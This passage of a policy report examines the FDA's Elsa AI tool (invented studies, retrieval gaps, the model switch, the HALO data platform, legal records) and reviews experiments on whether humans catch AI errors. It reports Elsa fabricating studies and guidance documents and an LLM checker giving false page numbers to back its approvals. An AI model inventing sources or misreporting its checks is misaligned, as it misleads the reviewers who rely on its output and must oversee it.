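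The FDA launched Elsa on 2 June, four weeks early. The agency said staff were already using the tool to speed up reviews of clinical trial protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and pick targets for inspection. It said Elsa could also summarize side effects, compare drug labels and write code for databases. Some of these tasks are much easier to check than others. A reviewer can check a label comparison in a few minutes, but would have to go back to the reports to find out whether a summary of 2,000 side-effect reports had left out an important one.

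*FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quotes Makary as saying in his launch video that a reviewer told him "what took him two to three days, now takes six minutes". The remark doesn't identify the reviewer or the task, and it is unclear whether the six minutes included checking the result. Makary may have meant Liu, whose example was very similar, in which case both announcements relied on one person's experience.

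Two to three eight-hour days come to between 960 and 1,440 minutes, so Elsa would have made this task 160 to 240 times faster. A whole review cannot speed up nearly as much. According to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), a law firm's account of a conference, FDA officials said staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, regulatory history and submissions. Even if AI eliminated that work, the other half would take as long as before, so the review would be at most twice as fast. Companies might not notice the difference because, as King & Spalding pointed out, the FDA works to review deadlines tied to the fees companies pay.

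### The claim that Elsa could not hallucinate

The first staff accounts were mixed. Two senior officials told Al-Faruque that Elsa gave outdated answers. It named Robert Califf as commissioner, although he had left in 2025, and it named a chief counsel who had left in 2021. At the time, Elsa ran on Anthropic's model Claude. Its public data went up to April 2024, which explains why it missed Califf's departure but not why it missed the chief counsel's.

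Another reviewer had better results. The reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa about them, compared them with international standards and checked the answers, finding "two minor mistakes". The error rate is unknown because the number of answers was not reported. The reviewer thought Elsa did well because it was working from uploaded documents.

Later that month Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, told a conference that Elsa has to cite sources when staff use it to work on documents and that "it can't hallucinate". RAPS's *FDA* (2025), an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports that he then narrowed the claim, saying that Elsa could hallucinate like any other LLM without a document library, but not if it had to cite documents from one. Walsh also said that about 6,000 staff used Elsa each week, that pop-up messages reminded them to verify its output, and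 that several people see a document before it leaves the agency.

In July, CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three described Elsa as helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies and misrepresented real research. One told CNN, "Anything that you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable."

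A reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it invented FDA guidance documents. One invented document was so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for it, though the reviewer had heard part of this account from those colleagues. Another employee asked Elsa for a link to a legal reference they knew existed and got a broken link.

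Makary replied that staff did not have to use AI, according to CNN's story as carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025). According to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*, Walsh conceded to CNN that Elsa was no different from many other LLMs. A spokesperson for the health department, HHS, told NOTUS that such models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training. Elsa displays instructions to verify its responses and a statement that human experts must make all regulatory decisions.

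This reply makes the individual reviewer responsible for Elsa's mistakes, which fits the FDA's practice of having reviewers sign their own memos, but it is less convincing as a safeguard. Makary had ordered every centre to adopt the technology within eight weeks, and HHS had dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). Reviewers with fewer colleagues and the same deadlines have less time to double-check Elsa's output. Makary told CNN that most staff used Elsa for organisational work, including finding studies, the task in which employees reported that it made things up.

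The staff accounts are good evidence that Elsa invented sources, especially since HHS did not deny it, but they cannot show how often. If 1% of answers contained an invented source, someone who asked 20 questions each workday would see about one a week, while a colleague who asked two would see about one every ten weeks. Enthusiasts and critics could therefore both be describing the same tool accurately. Employees with complaints may also have been more willing to talk to a journalist, and Makary had an incentive to repeat the most impressive example he heard.

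### Why citations do not prevent every error

It is unclear whether the employees who saw invented studies had connected Elsa to a document library, so their accounts do not directly refute Walsh's narrower claim. The way such systems work does. Chew and Yang (2026), in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, a column by an attorney and an AI adviser, describe Elsa as a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, which the consulting firm Deloitte built. In a typical system of this kind, software cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same to the reviewer's question and compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector p:

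similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The software gives the LLM the question and the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, and the LLM writes an answer that cites them. The LLM invents less because it can copy facts from the passages instead of reconstructing them from memory. If the software also rejects any citation that is not in the library, the LLM cannot cite a study that does not exist.

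Suppose a reviewer asks whether an experimental drug harmed anyone's liver. The company's summary reports no liver failure. An appendix table shows that three patients had liver enzymes at ten times the normal limit, but the table is nearly all numbers and ranks fourteenth in the search results. The LLM receives only the top ten passages and answers that there was no sign of liver damage, citing the summary. The answer is wrong even though the citation leads to a real document. If the table had ranked higher, the LLM could still have confused the drug group with the placebo group, or attached the right number to the wrong study.

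Questions that draw on several documents are riskier. If an answer needs five passages and the search finds each one 90% of the time, it will find all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), assuming the misses are independent.

In BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*, Adam Rodman, a professor at Harvard Medical School, said that retrieval may reduce the number of hallucinations but "make those remaining hallucinations harder to spot". This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement of Elsa, but the liver example suggests why he is probably right. A reviewer who looks up an invented study soon finds that it does not exist, but has to read the appendix to catch the mistake about the liver. Rodman also doubted that human checking would catch most errors, because people tend to trust AI systems.

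### A new model under the same name

The FDA released Elsa 2.0 and 3.0 over the following months, which Athni describes as incremental upgrades. In December 2025 the agency announced plans for more agentic AI, which carries out several steps on its own, in premarket reviews, inspections and administration.

Elsa's underlying model then changed for reasons unrelated to drug review. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*, the FDA told staff in a banner on an internal website that Google's Gemini was already available in Elsa and would become its main model. An FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude was by far the most useful available tool for serious scientific work. The agency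 had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts for Claude, and the employee feared that the change would "wipe out 18 months of efforts".

That is one person's preference, and Gemini may do the work as well or better. Outsiders can't tell without a test of both models on the same FDA documents. Chew and Yang argue that Deloitte had tuned every part of Elsa to Claude and would have to rebuild and revalidate the whole system. This is probably too strong, because the search component can often stay the same when the model that writes the answers changes. But a prompt that makes one model quote exact figures may lead another to round them, so staff would at least have to repeat their tests. In a second column, *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (2026), Chew and Yang found little public information on how Deloitte planned to test the new version.

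The FDA apparently also moved Elsa to a different cloud. It launched the tool in what it called a "GovCloud" environment, which Chew and Yang identify as Amazon's. By May 2026 it described Elsa as running on Google's cloud. Athni says the first version already ran on Google's cloud, so the date of the move is uncertain. A company whose application was under review that spring could not tell which model had processed it. At EFSA, a change like this would require a new registration.

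### Elsa 4.0 and HALO

On 6 May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and announced that it had combined more than 40 sources of applications and other data into one platform, called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). Until then, staff had to upload documents to each chat. The FDA has begun to connect the two systems so that Elsa can search the agency's data itself. The FDA had originally promised an AI system integrated with its internal data platforms by 30 June 2025.

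Elsa 4.0 can also build custom agents, draft documents, draw charts, convert scans into searchable text and search the web. Walsh said in 2025 that he did not know whether Elsa would ever have real-time internet access, which he called a big security risk. The FDA says Elsa now uses "refreshed secure web data" but still has no connection to the internet. Presumably it searches stored copies.

Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who may need earlier submissions, clearances of similar devices, clinical trials and reports of injuries. These used to sit in separate systems, but with HALO the reviewer could search them together. This could well both speed up and improve the review, since a tired reviewer with a deadline might previously have skipped one of the systems.

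But when Elsa chooses the files, reviewers see only the ones it found and may not realize that it missed a relevant one. They know which files Elsa is using if they choose them themselves.

| Mistake | Reviewer uploads the files | Elsa searches HALO |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | It is not among the uploaded files | The link fails or leads to something else |
| Misread source | Reading the cited passage reveals it | Reading the cited passage reveals it |
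| Relevant passage omitted | Reading the rest of the files reveals it | Reading the rest of the retrieved files may reveal it |
| Relevant document omitted | The reviewer may notice that a file was never uploaded | Only a separate search reveals it |

An empty result is especially hard to interpret. If Elsa finds no reports of liver damage with similar drugs, there may be none, or the reports may use different words, come from a badly converted scan, or belong to another centre. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Sridhar Mantha, then the FDA's acting chief information officer, describing HALO's data as "compartmentalized and segmented by center". Segmentation protects confidential files, but a reviewer without access to a file might get the same empty result as if the file did not exist. Elsa could reduce the problem by listing the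 sources it searched and those it could not open.

The FDA says human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Reviewers could come close to verifying all inputs when they uploaded a handful of files. With HALO, nobody can verify that all the relevant inputs are there without searching again by another route, which would use up much of the time saved. Mantha told the conference that the FDA connects its models to data in a way that leaves an audit trail. Because the trail shows which documents Elsa retrieved, it helps with misread sources, but it doesn't show documents the search missed.

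Elsa's searches matter for toxicology too. Skadden reports that the FDA uses AI to help assess how toxic substances are from published papers. Steven Musser, who oversees food research at the FDA, warned the same conference that AI does not judge the quality of evidence and might just report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not. In EFSA's sucralose assessment, reviewers dropped 46 of 110 toxicity studies after checking them for bias, and a simple count would have included all 110. Musser also said that answers can vary from one query to the next. A reviewer who repeats a search and gets different documents learns that the first list was incomplete, but few people repeat a search that seems to have worked.

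### The missing error rate

The most precise accuracy figure that FDA officials gave at the conference was 98%, for AI-assisted redaction, the removal of trade secrets from documents before the agency releases them to the public. As in abstract screening, overall accuracy can hide serious errors. In a file of 1,000 passages with 30 confidential ones, a tool with 98% accuracy would make 20 errors, and all 20 could be confidential passages it failed to redact. The figure also doesn't measure how well Elsa reads a toxicity study.

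Tiffany Branch, another FDA official, said that the agency processes requests for documents 85% more efficiently with AI. That is plausible for a repetitive task with about 12,000 requests a year, but Eglovitch does not report how the figure was calculated. Elsa's 6,000 weekly users show that many staff found it worth using, but Walsh's count included administrative work, so it is unclear how many relied on Elsa for science.

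The FDA may have better numbers internally. Skadden describes REN Bench, an automated system for validating LLM outputs against the agency's own data, but reports no results from it. Staff could estimate a rough error rate with little work by taking 400 answers at random and checking each citation against its source. If 20 answers were wrong, the true rate would probably lie between 3% and 8%. This would be a one-time check of one answer for every 15 of Elsa's 6,000 weekly users. Measuring omissions would take more work. Staff could choose finished reviews for which they already know all the relevant documents, ask Elsa the same questions and count how many of the documents it finds.

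Rodman recommended systematically comparing the tool's decisions with those of people. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told BioSpace that the FDA should be open about how it evaluates its own tools, since it is the leading authority on evaluating other people's. His point is fair, because an FDA reviewer would be unlikely to accept a drug company's safety claim if the evidence were one enthusiastic user and a count of weekly logins.

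### Changes at the top

Makary left on 12 May 2026, six days after the launch of Elsa 4.0. Axios' *Makary's exit creates new uncertainty at FDA* (2026) attributes his exit to criticism inside the administration and complaints from investors about unpredictable drug decisions, not to Elsa. Kyle Diamantas, who had run the FDA's food centre, became acting commissioner. By July, Walsh and Mantha had also left. Diamantas said AI remained a top priority, but Fakhouri told PharmaVoice it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency.

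The departures matter because these men gave many of the assurances about Elsa in press releases and interviews. Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026) warns that policies announced informally are easier to reverse and harder to defend in court. Diamantas has confirmed that Makary's informal statements are not official policy, according to PharmaVoice. A promise that experts verify everything might therefore not be binding unless the FDA has also put it in an internal rule.

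In September the FDA appointed Jared Seehafer, an adviser in the commissioner's office, to the new post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. Trump has nominated Heidi Overton as commissioner, and RAPS's *This Week* reported in November that the Senate health committee had scheduled a vote on her nomination.

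That month the agency also updated its public account of its AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 requires the term (FDA, 2026). The new name does not mean the tools have become more capable. According to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026), staff can use the technology in an "assistive capacity" in reviews, inspections and investigations, and in the food programme its output informs scientific analysis but does not replace it. The FDA has set up two councils to oversee and support the technology's use, one for external policy and one for internal operations. The internal council would be a natural body to publish an error rate.

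### Disclosure, confidential data and the record

King & Spalding asked in May 2025 whether companies would know that AI had helped to review their applications. A company that knew could argue, in an internal appeal or in court, that the AI had too much influence. Fakhouri still found transparency lacking in July 2026. The White House memorandum M-25-21 helps only a little, because its strict rules cover only AI that is a principal basis for a decision, and the FDA presents Elsa as an assistant.

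Official statements about the FDA's use of AI have not always been reliable either. Skadden reports that FDA officials had publicly denied using AI for enforcement or other external communications, but acknowledged at the 2026 conference that they used it in connection with warning letters about drug advertising. They may have meant that AI helps find problems and people write the letters. Whether AI found the problem or wrote the letter matters less to the company that receives it than whether anybody checked the alleged violation.

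HALO also makes confidentiality a more pressing problem. Skadden explains that the FDA may not use one company's application to inform its review of another's. The FDA has said since 2025 that it does not train its models on data from industry, which should stop a model from memorising trade secrets. But a model can also reveal secrets from documents it retrieves. If Elsa combined two rival applications in one answer, it would break this rule even if it had not been trained on either. Segmentation by centre would not prevent this on its own, because rival drugs often go to the same centre. The FDA's tools for controlling access by user would also have to separate applications. Skadden adds that the old systems kept some data apart only because they were clumsy, so a reviewer could now combine files by accident.

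In US law, a court reviewing an agency's decision normally relies on the administrative record, the material that the agency considered. Jason Conaty, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told BioSpace that if AI helped make a decision, it might be impossible to reconstruct how. Chew and Yang worry that the record might contain two conflicting AI analyses of the same data if a review was under way during the change from Claude to Gemini. Such a conflict would be embarrassing, but a court would not necessarily overturn the decision because of it. Human reviewers at the FDA also disagree in writing, and a senior official can explain which view prevailed and why.

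The record is less useful when Elsa has missed something. If a reviewer misreads a study, the company can compare the signed memo with the study and point to the mistake. But if Elsa fails to retrieve an earlier FDA review that reached the opposite conclusion about a similar drug, that review may not be in the record, and the company may have no right to see it because it concerns a competitor. The reviewer who signed the memo would have to answer for the omission, even though other people chose the search software and the reviewer saw no sign on the screen that a document was missing.

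## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

FDA reviewers who sign memos that draw on Elsa, and EFSA staff who approve tables filled in by an LLM, are supposed to find the tool's mistakes before anyone relies on them. Agencies' rules on AI assume that a competent person can do this by checking the output. Researchers can test the assumption by giving people output with known errors and counting how many they correct. They have mostly tested doctors, recruiters and civil servants, but a few recent experiments involve experts who extract data from studies or read summaries of them, which is much closer to risk assessment.

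### Why people accept wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation. Some of the clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms using suggestions that the researchers had simulated but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

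| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Rating a mammogram requires judgement, so an unsure radiologist may reasonably defer to a system that has been right ten times in a row. But someone checking the dose in a rat study has no reason to defer after looking it up, because it is printed in the paper.

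Whether a checker looks up an extracted value depends partly on time. Macnamara (2026), a commentary on using AI for data extraction, describes a test in which eight LLMs took less than an hour to extract hundreds of thousands of data points, a task estimated to take a person at least 6,500 hours. Checking 200,000 values at one minute each would take over 3,300 hours, and an agency that bought the tool to save time is unlikely to allow that. People also defer more when an output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

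Rare errors are easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A more accurate tool may therefore make the people who check it less attentive.

Fluent writing probably adds to the problem, because a confident sentence about liver damage reads the same whether or not it is true. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

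The order in which a checker reads the table and the paper also matters. A checker who sees "550 mg" in the table first is looking for confirmation, and may accept any 550 in the paper. A checker who starts with the paper will write down 55 and notice the conflict. Macnamara raises a related concern that refining prompts over several rounds may make the human and AI extractions less independent. If reviewers keep adjusting the prompt until the LLM's extractions match their own, the match is no longer much of a check.

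### Advice that people expect

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands that found no automation bias. Participants received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

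In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whatever the source of the prediction. The researchers call this selective adherence. They did not find it in the third experiment, where the participants were civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. The researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

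Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers a mock predictive policing system. The officers selectively trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

Toxicology has little in common with teachers' contracts or police patrols, but assessors also have expectations. If decades of studies have found no harm from a sweetener, a summary that reports no harm will seem right to them, while one that reports a new hazard will make them check the paper. They will then catch most of the false alarms but fewer of the false reassurances, which are more dangerous.

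The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on oversight, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

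A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both advised groups which model they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how each characteristic had affected the model's grade.

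Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic model as much as the other one, and it turned their slight preference for women into discrimination against women. But they did not follow either model very closely. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overall pattern as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

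The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The study is weaker evidence about checking extracted data, because the professionals had no document to check for the right answer. It is more relevant to abstract screening and risk-of-bias assessment, where assessors also rely on judgment. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether its advice had been correct. Assessors who reject an LLM's rating of a study also rarely find out whether the rating was correct.

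### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

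On average, combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. If scores follow a bell curve, an average combination would score higher than about 74% of people working alone, but higher than only about 41% of the better partner's scores.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). They illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment.

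| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

These experiments suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People who do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, so some of their corrections introduce errors.

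If otto-SR's test results held for toxicology, abstract screening would be more like the hotel reviews, since the system found more of the relevant studies than people did. A reviewer who could discard papers that otto-SR had kept might then do more harm than good, which is a reason to keep any paper that either of them selects. In EFSA's 2026 search on new genomic techniques, however, a third reviewer usually sided with the person when the person and the program disagreed. An agency therefore has to measure whether the person or the program is better at each task before it decides whose decision is final.

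More than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis gave the person the final decision, as agencies' rules do. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their results were better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Most of the experiments predate the spread of LLMs, and 85% of the effects concerned choices between fixed options. When the task was to create something, such as text or images, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but this difference was not statistically significant either. People and AI may therefore work together better on drafting an opinion than on classifying abstracts.

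### Experts who check drafts, summaries and tables

Doctors increasingly start from an AI draft when they answer patients' online messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* summarises an experiment in which some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, although they were competent to spot the errors and had the authority to rewrite the text. Checking these drafts resembles checking an AI-drafted paragraph of an EFSA opinion, but a doctor spends far less time on a message than a panel spends on its conclusions, and several people read an opinion before EFSA publishes it.

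Literature summaries are closer to what assessors use. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists compared summaries written by experts with summaries from Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They identified the expert's summary in 32 of 50 attempts (64%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four. In the other 18 attempts, they mistook an LLM's summary for the expert's.

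Only reviewers who correctly identified the author mentioned correctness, AI mistakes or how the author had combined the evidence. Some also noticed errors that no human would make, such as a summary that described itself as a systematic review. The specialists were asked to identify the author, not to correct mistakes, so the study does not give a detection rate. It does show that experts cannot rely on style to recognise an LLM's work.

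*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like an EFSA assessment. The experiment took place within six ongoing systematic reviews, on subjects such as hospital infections and support for bereaved people. For each of 63 studies, one team extracted the data in the traditional way. In a parallel team, a version of Claude extracted the data first and a person verified it. Adjudicators who did not know which team had produced which entry compared the two and checked the original papers when the entries differed.

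Of 9,341 data items, 9.0% were wrong when a person checked the LLM's extraction and 11.0% were wrong when people extracted the data without the LLM. Major errors, which could lead to false conclusions if uncorrected, were almost equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. The median time per study fell from 125 to 84 minutes with the LLM.

This is good evidence that checked AI extraction can match the usual method, which itself makes many mistakes. In Gartlehner's presentation *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (2025), most of the remaining errors were missing items, at 5.5% with AI and 6.5% without. Invented data was more common with AI, at 0.8% compared with 0.5%. About 75 invented values got past the people checking Claude, compared with about 47 in the tables that people produced alone. The time saved also varied, and in the review of nerve blocks for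 pain, the AI-assisted method took longer, at a median of 85 minutes compared with 60.

Saving 41 minutes per study would save an agency about 44 hours on the 64 animal and human studies that remained in the sucralose assessment. The actual saving could be larger or smaller, since toxicology papers contain different data and the experiment used models from 2023 and 2024. The experiment also does not show how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught, because the published error rates cover only the finished tables. An agency needs that number to predict how well checking will work with another tool.

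### Counting the errors that remain

Suppose an LLM extracts 1,000 values and gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 50 errors. A checker compares every value with the original paper and catches 60% of the errors. That removes 30 and leaves 20. In general:

errors left = values × error rate × (1 − share caught by the first reader) × (1 − share caught by the second)

A second reader who also catches 60% of the errors reduces the 20 that the first reader missed to 8, if the two readers' misses are independent. They often won't be, because both readers may overlook a footnote that corrects a dose, or trust the same familiar-looking unit. If the second reader catches only 30% of what the first missed, 14 errors remain.

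A full second reading is expensive, so the agency might instead check only the 100 values that could change the conclusion, such as the doses, group sizes and body weights in the most important rat study. If errors are spread evenly, five of the 50 errors are among these 100 values.

| Checking | Values read | Errors left | Errors left among the 100 key values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 5 |
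| One reader | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Two readers, independent misses | 2,000 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Two readers, overlapping misses | 2,000 | 14 | 1.4 |
| One reader, and a second for the key values | 1,100 | 18.8 | 0.8 |

The targeted check hardly changes the total number of errors, but it protects the key values as well as a full second reading would, with a tenth of the extra work. It fails if the agency misidentifies the key values. Checking a random sample gives a rough estimate of the error rate but corrects few errors. A perfect check of 100 random values after the first reading would find about two of the 20 remaining errors.

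A catch rate of 60% is probably too high. The physicians caught about a third of the faulty drafts. In earlier studies that Gartlehner cites, one person extracting data alone made errors in 34% to 36% of cases, which fell to between 16% and 24% when a second person verified the work. Verification removed about 30% to 55% of the errors, though this is a rough comparison across several studies. Two people extracting data independently made slightly fewer errors, at 14% to 16%.

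A better tool can also weaken the case for checking it. If the tool's error rate fell to 1%, a table of 1,000 values would contain ten errors. If the checker, who now sees few errors, caught only 30% of them, seven would remain. The table would be more accurate than before, but someone would have read 1,000 values to correct three. A manager would be tempted to drop the check, even if one of those three was the dose used to set a safe intake.

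An agency could use an LLM as the second reader, but it should test the LLM first. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a human-made table covering ten sources and asked an LLM to check it. They changed dates, misdescribed some studies' aims, swapped rows and columns, and inserted four random pieces of text. The LLM caught two of about 61 faulty cells, a wrong date and one piece of random text. It also gave false page numbers to support some of its approvals. Newer models may do much better, but a tool that approves nearly everything would leave most errors in place and make the people who rely on the table more confident in it.

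### Green and Elish on oversight and blame

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The policies then make flawed tools look legitimate, because an agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the person who checks it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

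His argument applies quite directly to SOP_058. EFSA's compliance function could approve an extraction tool on the condition that a second person checks every dose, without anyone testing how many errors that person catches. If checkers catch 60% of the errors, the condition reduces the risk by 60%, but the register would show only that the tool has a human check.

Green's case is weaker where a reviewer can look up the right answer in a document. Much of the research behind it concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which no overseer can look up. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine gives an example of oversight working, in which child welfare experts corrected an algorithm's mistakes. But it also reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked.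 The piece calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight itself, which is close to Green's demand for evidence.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators, who had little chance of knowing this.

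An FDA reviewer who must answer for a document that Elsa failed to retrieve is in a similar position. At EFSA the panel shares the blame for an opinion, but the staff member who approved a faulty table would still be the easiest to identify. Even if Elish is right, someone should sign, because somebody has to explain the conclusion to the company or the public, and a person who expects to be asked has a reason to look carefully. But an agency can reasonably hold a checker responsible for an error only if it gave that person the time, documents and authority to find it, and holds the managers who set those conditions responsible for the rest.

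### Designs that improve checking

Interface designers have often tried to help reviewers by explaining the AI's output or showing its confidence level. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

More specific warnings may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings from three other LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic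 reasoning than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

EFSA could adapt this by having three different models extract the same table and marking the values where they disagree. The main danger is that all three will misread a value in the same way, leaving it unmarked, and the checker will probably skip it. Linking each value to the sentence or table it came from is simpler and makes the source easier to look up. EMA already advises its staff to ask LLMs for exact quotations for this purpose. The FDA's pop-up reminders to verify Elsa's output help less because they don't make checking any easier.

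People can also form their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a 2026 systematic review, two reviewers extracted the data independently and only then compared their results with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This preserves the reviewers' independence but saves no time, because the AI is an additional reader. An agency could compromise by having a toxicologist extract only the 100 key values without seeing the LLM's table.

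The closest match to this method that an agency has described in detail is EFSA's use of DistillerSR as a second screener, with another person to settle disagreements. It offers the same protection as long as the human screener decides before seeing the program's output. EFSA's 2020 searches on yeasts and *Bacillus* lacked this safeguard.

An agency could test whether its reviewers catch AI errors by planting wrong values in a table that an AI tool has extracted. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. If an agency plants 20 wrong values and the checker finds 12 of them and 30 real errors, the catch rate is about 60%, so the table probably contained about 50 real errors and 20 remain. With only 20 planted values this estimate is rough, and the number remaining could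 plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 48. Pooling the results of several tables would narrow the range. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, and staff must remove them all before anyone uses the table.

No agency appears to have reported testing its own staff with seeded errors. The FDA, which asks companies to test the "human-AI team", has published no such test of its own reviewers working with Elsa. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias but does not prescribe how to measure or reduce it.

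Agencies could also set a minimum time for checking before they count any savings. Gartlehner and colleagues' reviews averaged about 148 data items per study, so the AI-assisted team's 84 minutes allowed roughly half a minute for each. That was enough to match the traditional method, but 9% of the items were still wrong. EFSA's plan sets a target for efficiency gains in 2027 but no minimum for the hours staff should spend checking the new tools' output.

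## What companies, scientists and consumer groups say

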